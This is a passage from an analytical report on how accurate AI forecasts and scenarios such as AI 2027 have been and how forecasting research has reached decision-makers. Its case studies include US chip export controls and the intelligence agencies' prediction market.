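In the invented example, the government could build capacity and automatically restrict large models if a warning sign appeared. If the sign appears in time in half of rapid futures, and acting on it raises the payoff from −10 to 0, the trigger adds 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 to the expected value. But if the sign also appears by mistake in one in ten slow futures, restrictions would turn a payoff of 7 into −8 in those cases, lowering the expected value by 0.7 × 0.1 × 15 = 1.05. The automatic trigger therefore does more harm than good unless officials can check the warning before they act.

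Sarma and colleagues also prefer triggers that start a reassessment to ones that put a policy into effect. They point out that AI systems have passed professional exams and many other milestones without any one of them dramatically changing policy, partly because people disagreed about what each meant. A reassessment could end without a decision, so a useful trigger would also specify who has to decide, by when, and which measures are ready to use.

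One of their suggested triggers is AI completing multiweek software projects alone. At the recent pace, METR's time horizons will reach two working weeks by about March 2027, so an agency relying on that trigger has little time to prepare. Another is AI automating more than half of AI research. This is closer to what officials need to know, but they may not be able to observe it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, was heavily redacted.

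Some measures have to be in place before any trigger is met. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, take years of legislation and administration to set up.

### Vivid stories

The main objection to detailed scenarios is that each added detail makes a story more convincing and less probable. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has an 11% chance. Experts get this wrong too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

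*AI 2027* is open to this objection. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more entertaining, though he said the content was his best attempt at predicting what would happen. A column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), called it essentially rigorously researched science fiction. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. These statements are consistent, because a year can be the most likely one with a probability of only 15% if the rest is spread over decades. But most readers won't make that distinction when the year is in the title. Readers could make the opposite mistake with *AI 2040* and take its date for a forecast when it is a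 goal.

Forecasts can also shape what they describe. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then built its plans around it, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. A widely read story about a race to superintelligence could likewise persuade investors and governments to join one, or frighten them into preventing it. If they prevented it, the forecast would look wrong because people had acted on it. Sarma and colleagues see a benefit too, since shared expectations can help people coordinate safety research and regulation.

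Defenders reply that writing out a future in detail exposes assumptions that a short policy proposal can hide. The AI Futures Project makes this argument in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). It recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and expects many AGI proposals to fail the test. In a comment on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader applied similar scrutiny, asking why a US government that thought AI companies were too powerful wouldn't simply take them over. The reader couldn't find that option in the scenario. This is a serious gap in a plan that depends on what the US government does, and it would have been harder to notice in a list of recommendations.

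Crisis exercises can expose gaps in the same way. Rich Girven, whose team runs RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, reports 52 two-hour sessions in a year and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. The stated goal is to find out which decisions and capabilities a crisis would require, not to make predictions. In earlier RAND exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. It would help officials to discover such disagreements before a crisis.

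The reply is a good defence of using scenarios to test plans, but it is less effective against the concern that a single gripping story can make a reader more certain about the future. Showing readers several futures helps with that. But when the probabilities are left out, as the OECD and the UK government do, readers may treat all five futures as equally likely, and a department may spend as much time on a remote one as on a probable one. A forecasting panel could estimate a rough probability range for each future, and officials could then check whether their choice would change within that range.

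## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

Since about 2021, most forecasts of what AI systems can do have predicted advances later than they happened, in one case by almost three decades. There is less evidence on forecasts of how AI would affect jobs, politics and public opinion, but several predicted faster change than occurred.

### Early predictions

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass for human in about 30% of short typed conversations. Many people have since predicted when human-level AI will arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single median year. The dates contradicted one another, and the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those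 that were still open. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, they misread a column showing how each person reached a prediction as showing whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, the groups did differ, though the data were sparse. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers.

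Few of these early predictions came with probabilities, so nobody can score them properly. A better test began in August 2021, when the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI benchmarks. The best model then scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. By the end of June 2022, the best score was already 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

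### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

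By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had put on four AI results that did occur:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
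| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the probabilities in the table would give a Brier score of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. But this is weaker evidence than four independent failures would be, because one mistake, underestimating language models, probably explains most of the error.

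The results on climate technology help explain why the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters overall. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic about technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

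Simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. Both had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat trend extrapolation. An analyst should therefore usually start from the trend and ask forecasters to justify departures from it.

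### Forecasts for the year ahead

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 tested people who follow AI closely. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) counts 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most of them came from the organisation's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
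|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
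| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but respondents who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model had less of the year's progress left to predict. o3 was announced while the survey was open, and it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 72%.

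The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure was out of date, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but that doesn't fully explain the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have raised it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Respondents doubted that models could give non-experts much help with biological weapons, and some expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report a higher risk.

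For 2026, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project added questions about how much AI speeds up research. Most of the answers won't be final until the year ends.

The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025. By its own grading, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities. It would be impressive if each event had looked 20% likely at the time and poor if each had looked 80% likely. Still, publishing every miss is much better than the usual practice in year-ahead commentary of never revisiting predictions.

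### Grading AI 2027

A scenario is harder to score than a survey because its parts depend on each other. A self-assessment of *AI 2027* measured pace. If an event predicted for 12 months after publication took 16 months, reality was moving at 75% of the scenario's speed.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

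The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about compute, and the graders thought this gave one subject too much weight. The choice affects any forecast based on the pace. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 84% of that pace it would arrive in July 2027, and at 58% in July 2028.

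In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may be because they stopped grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and some older compute predictions. At that point, the speed-up from AI in AI companies' own research was well behind the scenario. By November, using METR's estimate for Anthropic, they put the speed-up five months ahead. AI research may really have accelerated that much in three months, but a measure that changes so much so quickly probably also has a lot of error.

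The scenario was less accurate about what people and governments would do. It put the leading US company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but its writers now think the lead was two months at most. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but the writers found no sign that this had happened. Their biggest error was on public concern about AI, though they suspect that the poll question they used measures it poorly.

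These are the writers' own grades, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a check by MIT Technology Review, which found the scenario broadly right on revenue, data centre spending, power use, coding and hacking, and badly wrong on society, the economy and regulation. It also cites a tracker run by the consultant Johannes Haus, who split the scenario into 66 testable claims and until recently estimated real progress at about 70% of what the scenario predicted.

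Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar record. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. As with China in *AI 2027*, the mistake was mainly about what other companies and countries would do.

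### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers should have read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months.

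Todd includes his own mistakes, such as underestimating progress on FrontierMath. In August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. He gives two reasons for the error. First, progress had accelerated in 2024, but he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, when on the usual S-shaped curve it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

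The largest forecasting error Todd found was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem that famous by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new ideas.

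Todd's ranking is informal. He chose which forecasts to include, and company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their claims, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for those claims. In addition, most of the capability measures are in mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes company leaders look worse. The unsigned website tracks 12 prominent public claims and had settled five by August. Only the claim that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses include Dario Amodei's claim about AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The two verdicts differ partly because the website counts a claim that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd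 treats it as a small error. A year's delay matters much more to someone deciding whether to hire this spring than to someone planning a power station. The site also picks the most prominent claims, which are probably bolder than average.

### The 2026 time horizon forecast

The panel's spring 2026 survey is an early test of the same tendency. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened it on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

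The experts' forecast is close to what the old trend of doubling every seven months would have given. Starting from 1.5 hours on the day the survey opened, that trend reaches 3.4 hours at the end of December, while doubling every four months reaches 6.4 hours. The panel may not have extrapolated from the old trend, but its forecast fits a growth rate that AI had already exceeded for more than a year.

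METR's later results suggest the forecast was too low by more than half. GPT-6 Astra's implied 80% horizon is about eight hours, though that figure is rough. Todd had predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine.

GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon also reached 40 hours, the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, with a month of the year left. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results above the 80th percentile one time in five, so this isn't a failure by itself. But Cotra had already called the forecast much too conservative in early March, and most of the other misses were in the same direction.

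### Adoption, economic effects and harm

Forecasts about the wider world aren't all biased in the same direction. AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. According to Todd, superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most forecasters also underestimated use at work, expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the figure was 5.7%.

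Predictions about jobs have often expected change too soon. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This is only mild evidence of skill, because assuming no change was also one of the simple rules that did well in the tournament.

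These results can all be true at once. A company can spend heavily on AI for its programmers without reorganising its other departments or cutting jobs, and that spending appears immediately in AI companies' revenue. An official who wants early warning of job losses should therefore look for changes in hiring and working practices, since AI companies' revenue could rise for years before employment changes much.

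There is the least evidence on how accurate forecasts of harm have been. OpenAI raised its risk ratings sooner than forecasters expected, and Epoch AI points to an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI could help with biological work. But both cases involve forecasts of dangerous capabilities rather than of people getting hurt. A forecaster can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still overestimate how often criminals will use it.

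A few years without a large disaster barely test a forecast of one. The panel's 62% chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 works out to about 4% a year if spread evenly over 24 years. Even if the forecast is exactly right, each year has about a 96% chance of passing without such an event, so its absence in 2026 is no reason to think the forecasters too gloomy.

### Probabilities for events without precedent

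Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI shouldn't guide policy. They accept probabilities that come from counting similar past events, as insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate the risk of an asteroid impact. Neither is available for AI extinction risk, which leaves only personal judgement. They think putting a number on that judgement makes it look more scientific than it is.

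In a forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In a cost-benefit calculation that multiplies the damage by the probability, the experts' estimate would justify about eight times as much spending as the superforecasters'.

Keeping score won't settle such a disagreement soon. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is worse than the best possible one by

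(*q* − *p*)²

If the true chance of an event such as human extinction is 1%, a forecaster who says 3% will score only 0.0004 worse per question, on average, than one who says 1%. Luck affects scores so much more than this that it would take about 400 independent questions to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence. Nobody has 400 comparable events to ask about, and if humans went extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts.

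One reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A government that spends nothing on preventing a disaster is acting as if the risk were too small to matter, even if nobody has estimated it. A written estimate at least gives other people something to argue with. Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose scenarios rather than as precise estimates to plan around. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. This is sensible, but there are far more imaginable disasters than any government can prepare for, so planners still need some idea of which are likely enough to justify the spending.

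Forecasts of unprecedented events can also sometimes be tested. No AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, but forecasters had estimated the probability that one would, and their estimates turned out to be far too low. Readers can use that record to judge later forecasts. A 2% forecast of a new AI capability deserves less trust than a 2% forecast of a coup, because superforecasters have a much better record on geopolitics.

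The critics are right that nobody should set a budget by treating a precise probability, such as 0.38% or 3%, as a measurement. Their argument is weaker against using a wide range. If a safeguard is worth buying even at 0.38%, an official can buy it without deciding who is right. If it is worth buying only at 3%, the official knows that the decision depends on a number nobody can check, and can look for a cheaper safeguard or for evidence about one of the steps that would lead to the disaster.

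### From short-term skill to long-term questions

Short-term accuracy has so far been little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts about AI to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and views about long-term risk. Epoch AI reported a similar result from the AI Digest survey, in which respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

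One reason is that small errors in a growth rate compound, so a forecaster with the wrong rate can still have a good record for a while. After four months, a quantity that doubles every four months is only about a third larger than one that doubles every seven, and a noisy measurement could easily hide the difference. After five years, it is 86 times as large.

The questions also change with the time horizon. Assuming that things will carry on much as before usually works well for forecasts one year ahead, and may be part of why superforecasters succeed. Over 25 years, the answer may depend on whether AI takes over AI research or governments restrict AI. Forecasters get little practice at predicting breaks like these. For related reasons, Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that expert judgement was unsuited to predicting when AI would arrive.

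The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because thirty-eight questions, several of them easy, measure one person's skill poorly, and errors in that measurement would hide a modest link. The questions also covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Someone's record on AI questions alone might be a better guide to their views on AI, but too few of those questions have resolved so far to find out.

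Long-term forecasts also include claims about the near future. A person who expected slow progress because language models would never do original mathematics can no longer give that reason, even if their other forecasts were accurate. They may still have other good reasons, such as how slowly hospitals and courts change.

Most of the recent forecasts of AI capabilities were too late, so some adjustment toward earlier dates makes sense, but it can go too far. Forecasters who expected rapid progress on SWE-bench in 2025 overestimated it, and Todd now thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

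Researchers are starting to study how quickly forecasting skill fades as questions become less familiar. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats this as a central problem now that AI forecasters match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The tournament's next set of questions will provide more evidence when it falls due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

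## How the work reaches decision-makers and whether it changes decisions

Even an accurate forecast is useful to an official only if they see it and it changes what they do. Researchers can usually show that decision-makers have read their work by pointing to citations and invitations to testify before committees. Showing that the work changed a decision is much harder, because that requires knowing what the decision would otherwise have been. As 80,000 Hours points out, it can also be hard to tell afterwards whether the policy was good or bad.

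### Chip export controls

The best-documented case of influence is the US decision in October 2022 to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three years earlier, such restrictions were a specialist interest at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose founding director was Jason Matheny.

CSET's researchers looked for a product that China needed, couldn't make and could buy from only a few countries friendly to the United States. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines, so Washington would need help from both governments.

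CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2020, advised against expanding controls on chips yet. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to build its own factories, so the US and its allies would first have to restrict the equipment those factories need. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, also discussed the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. This strategic analysis depends on who makes which machines and doesn't require probabilities or dates.

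The researchers also made their case to Congress. Matheny urged a House committee in September 2020 to support controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies, and Saif Khan testified to the Senate in March 2021. Congress had commissioned advice from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 report also recommended export controls on China. Matheny sat on that commission, so the two recommendations weren't fully independent.

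According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Matheny, Khan and their CSET colleagues Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had joined the Biden administration by 2021, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. As early as the presidential transition, they had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment. With backing from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they turned their ideas into a plan and extended it to AI chips. Biden approved the plan by early 2022.

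This is good evidence that the reports changed a decision. The people who wrote them helped write the policy, and The Wire China based its account on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Gregory Allen, an analyst at another Washington think tank, told the publication that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. But in WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, several former officials said Chhabra's bureaucratic skill was central to making the strategy happen, so the same reports might have achieved much less if their authors had stayed at Georgetown.

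The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, but found that suppliers could avoid the rule by shipping from outside the US. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to goods made anywhere with American technology, using an obscure provision called the foreign direct product rule. It also pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Biden administration might therefore have tightened the controls even without anyone from CSET. CSET probably affected the controls' target, breadth and speed more than whether they happened.

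The final policy also departed from CSET's early advice. It covered chips and equipment together, and the US announced it before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to take part, which they did the following January. Events helped set the date. The staff already had a plan when Nvidia was about to start full production of its H100 chip and China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 created what one former official called an "enabling environment".

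The government's adoption of the controls doesn't show that they achieved their aim. Nvidia quickly designed modified chips for the Chinese market, and the government didn't ban those until a year after the first rule. The company's Chinese revenue almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. In August 2025 the second Trump administration reversed its own ban on selling China a less powerful Nvidia chip and a similar one from its rival AMD, in exchange for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

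A theme of ChinaTalk's late-2025 interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* is that technical understanding, rather than passion or lobbying, still moves policy on chips and AI. That describes 2022 better than 2025, when the National Security Council had lost much of its technical expertise and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was making deals directly with the president.

### Briefings, citations and company rules

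For most other channels, the evidence shows only that people read or heard the work. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that his staff have presented to the Congressional Budget Office, CAISI and the UK's science and technology department, among others, but he can't share many details. Outsiders therefore know officials heard the forecasts but can't tell whether they did anything differently as a result.

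Official reviews of evidence reach more officials at once. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, cites the institute's research. The citation probably matters more than a newspaper mention, because governments use the report as a shared starting point. However, the report describes evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments.

Epoch AI's figures may have come closer to influencing a rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A regulator choosing such a number needs to know how soon developers will pass it. At the recent rate of growth in training compute, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 18 months.

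An official EU question-and-answer document on these models refers to Epoch AI's work, so the research may have informed the threshold. But officials could have cited it to explain a number they had already chosen. In 2025 one forecaster, searching with help from an AI model, found explicit references to Epoch AI in only three policy documents, which were the EU document, a British discussion paper for the 2023 summit and a Dutch government paper on generative AI. The search was informal and may have missed some.

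AI companies can give forecasts a formal place in their safety frameworks, the rules that tie safeguards to what a model can do. By 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included informal forecasts of how much a model's measured abilities might improve before the next round of testing. If a model is just below a dangerous level and the next test is months away, such a forecast could justify stronger safeguards now. Anthropic said it wanted to improve these forecasts enough to rely on them when judging risk. Google DeepMind's framework didn't explicitly include forecasting, and OpenAI's mentioned it only in passing. Anthropic's policy isn't evidence that a forecast ever delayed a model.

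Rosenberg goes further and says that the institute's research has informed companies' decisions about these frameworks, mainly on biological and cyber risks. One critic replied that influencing the frameworks is no great success, because they are weak or companies ignore them when profits are at stake. The critic also worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk could have made the frameworks worse. Rosenberg answered that superforecasters and specialists have mostly agreed about the biological and cyber risks. That answer addresses the worry about low estimates but not the first objection, which nobody can assess without knowing what the companies changed.

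### A tournament and a call for better benchmarks

Grantmakers are easier to influence than governments, since a few people can decide how to spend the money. Coefficient Giving has its staff forecast the outcomes of their own grants and check the results. It has also commissioned forecasting research, including a long list of AI questions from the consultancy Arb Research. The 2025 search found no documented use of that list.

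There is better evidence for the effect of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants expected AI systems to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years. Their forecasts also showed that people who disagreed strongly about AI's dangers could expect similar benchmark scores, so even a perfect record of those scores wouldn't have settled much between them.

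Both findings were reasons to fund better tests, and Coefficient Giving later put out a call for proposals for them. According to Rosenberg, the tournament partly inspired the call, and people told the institute that the tournament had influenced the call's launch and design. Coefficient Giving's public announcement cites the tournament.

The citation is public proof that the funder's staff knew the results. The claim that the results changed what they did is second-hand and comes from an organisation with an interest in the answer, but it is specific and modest. AI models were visibly nearing the maximum scores on existing benchmarks at the time, so the funder might have acted without the tournament, perhaps later or with a different emphasis.

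The forecasts were useful for deciding whether to fund harder tests, even though participants badly underestimated how fast scores would rise. A funder needed to know that the existing tests would soon be too easy. If participants who expected slow progress already thought so, faster progress only strengthened the case for funding harder ones.

### AI 2027 and the vice president

Press attention brought *AI 2027* to the US vice president, and few forecasts of any kind are publicly known to have had so senior a reader. In May 2025 JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo on his podcast, that he had read the work.

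Vance's other answers give little sign that AI 2027 changed his policy. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. AI 2027 was meant to make readers take the loss of control seriously, but in its story China also steals an American model and races to catch up. A reader who already worried about China could finish it more determined to win the race.

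The White House published its AI Action Plan two months later, with "Winning the Race" in the title. It called for less regulation and faster construction of data centres, and it also gave CAISI the job of testing advanced models for national security risks. No public evidence connects that job to *AI 2027*, and CAISI's predecessor had tested models before the scenario came out.

The scenario's effect on individuals may be larger. It has inspired popular videos, and Rosenberg notes that forecasts of AI timelines and risks affect which careers people choose. Whether this improves their choices depends largely on whether the forecasts are right.

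### The intelligence agencies' prediction market

Policymakers might use forecasts more if their own staff produced them. US intelligence agencies tried this for a decade. In 2010 the office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, the agencies' research funder, opened a prediction market on a classified network. People in a prediction market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a 60% chance of the event. The agencies used points instead of money, and 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

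The prediction market's forecasts seem to have been good. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. Because the reports described likelihood in words, experienced analysts who hadn't taken part in the market estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were more accurate than these estimates. *Too soon to tell* (2019), a reply, objects that people in the market had chosen to forecast and received clear feedback, while report writers often faced deadlines that left no chance to update. The market's advantage may therefore be smaller than it looked.

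Hardly anyone used the forecasts. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the agencies' forecasting projects. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market, or about one or two a year.

A parallel IARPA competition, from 2010 to 2015, produced the Good Judgment Project, which identified superforecasters and gave their answers extra weight. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's. The agencies circulated the project's training material to analysts, but none of the 25 knew of any attempt to put its forecasts into a finished report.

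The market also lacked an owner. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their research mission. Funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues sorted what the interviewees told them into five kinds of obstacle:

| Obstacle | Interviewees (of 25) | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
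| Lack of interest | 14 | Decision-makers don't see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about value | 12 | Analysts and readers don't know how accurate the forecasts are |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | Busy analysts have no time for another system |
| Lack of transparency | 2 | Readers don't trust an unfamiliar method |

The counts are approximate because the main question asked how to make new forecasting projects permanent, and the researchers counted an obstacle if any one researcher thought an answer related to it. But the details interviewees gave make the pattern believable. One thought middle managers would fear a system that recorded their mistakes. Another noted that a crowd forecast gives a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's. An analyst who never used the market had assumed it was for "people who were bored" and had no real job.

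Many thought a senior supporter could solve much of this, because analysts would have a reason to include the crowd's forecast in each report if, for example, an under-secretary asked to see it. Fifteen of the 25 also supported requiring analysts to mention relevant forecasts and explain any disagreement, though others expected a requirement to become a formality. The obstacles are connected, since analysts have little reason to take a professional risk by including a forecast that their readers don't want.

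Companies have had similar trouble. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record for corporate markets, including the two largest ever run. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, by a former member of the Good Judgment Project, says that few organisations have tried internal forecasting and most of those have given it up.

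A founder of Cultivate Labs, which builds forecasting platforms, says he and his colleagues have worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. He says clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the results, never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. He has an obvious interest in saying the product worked, but his account matches the interviews.

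### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

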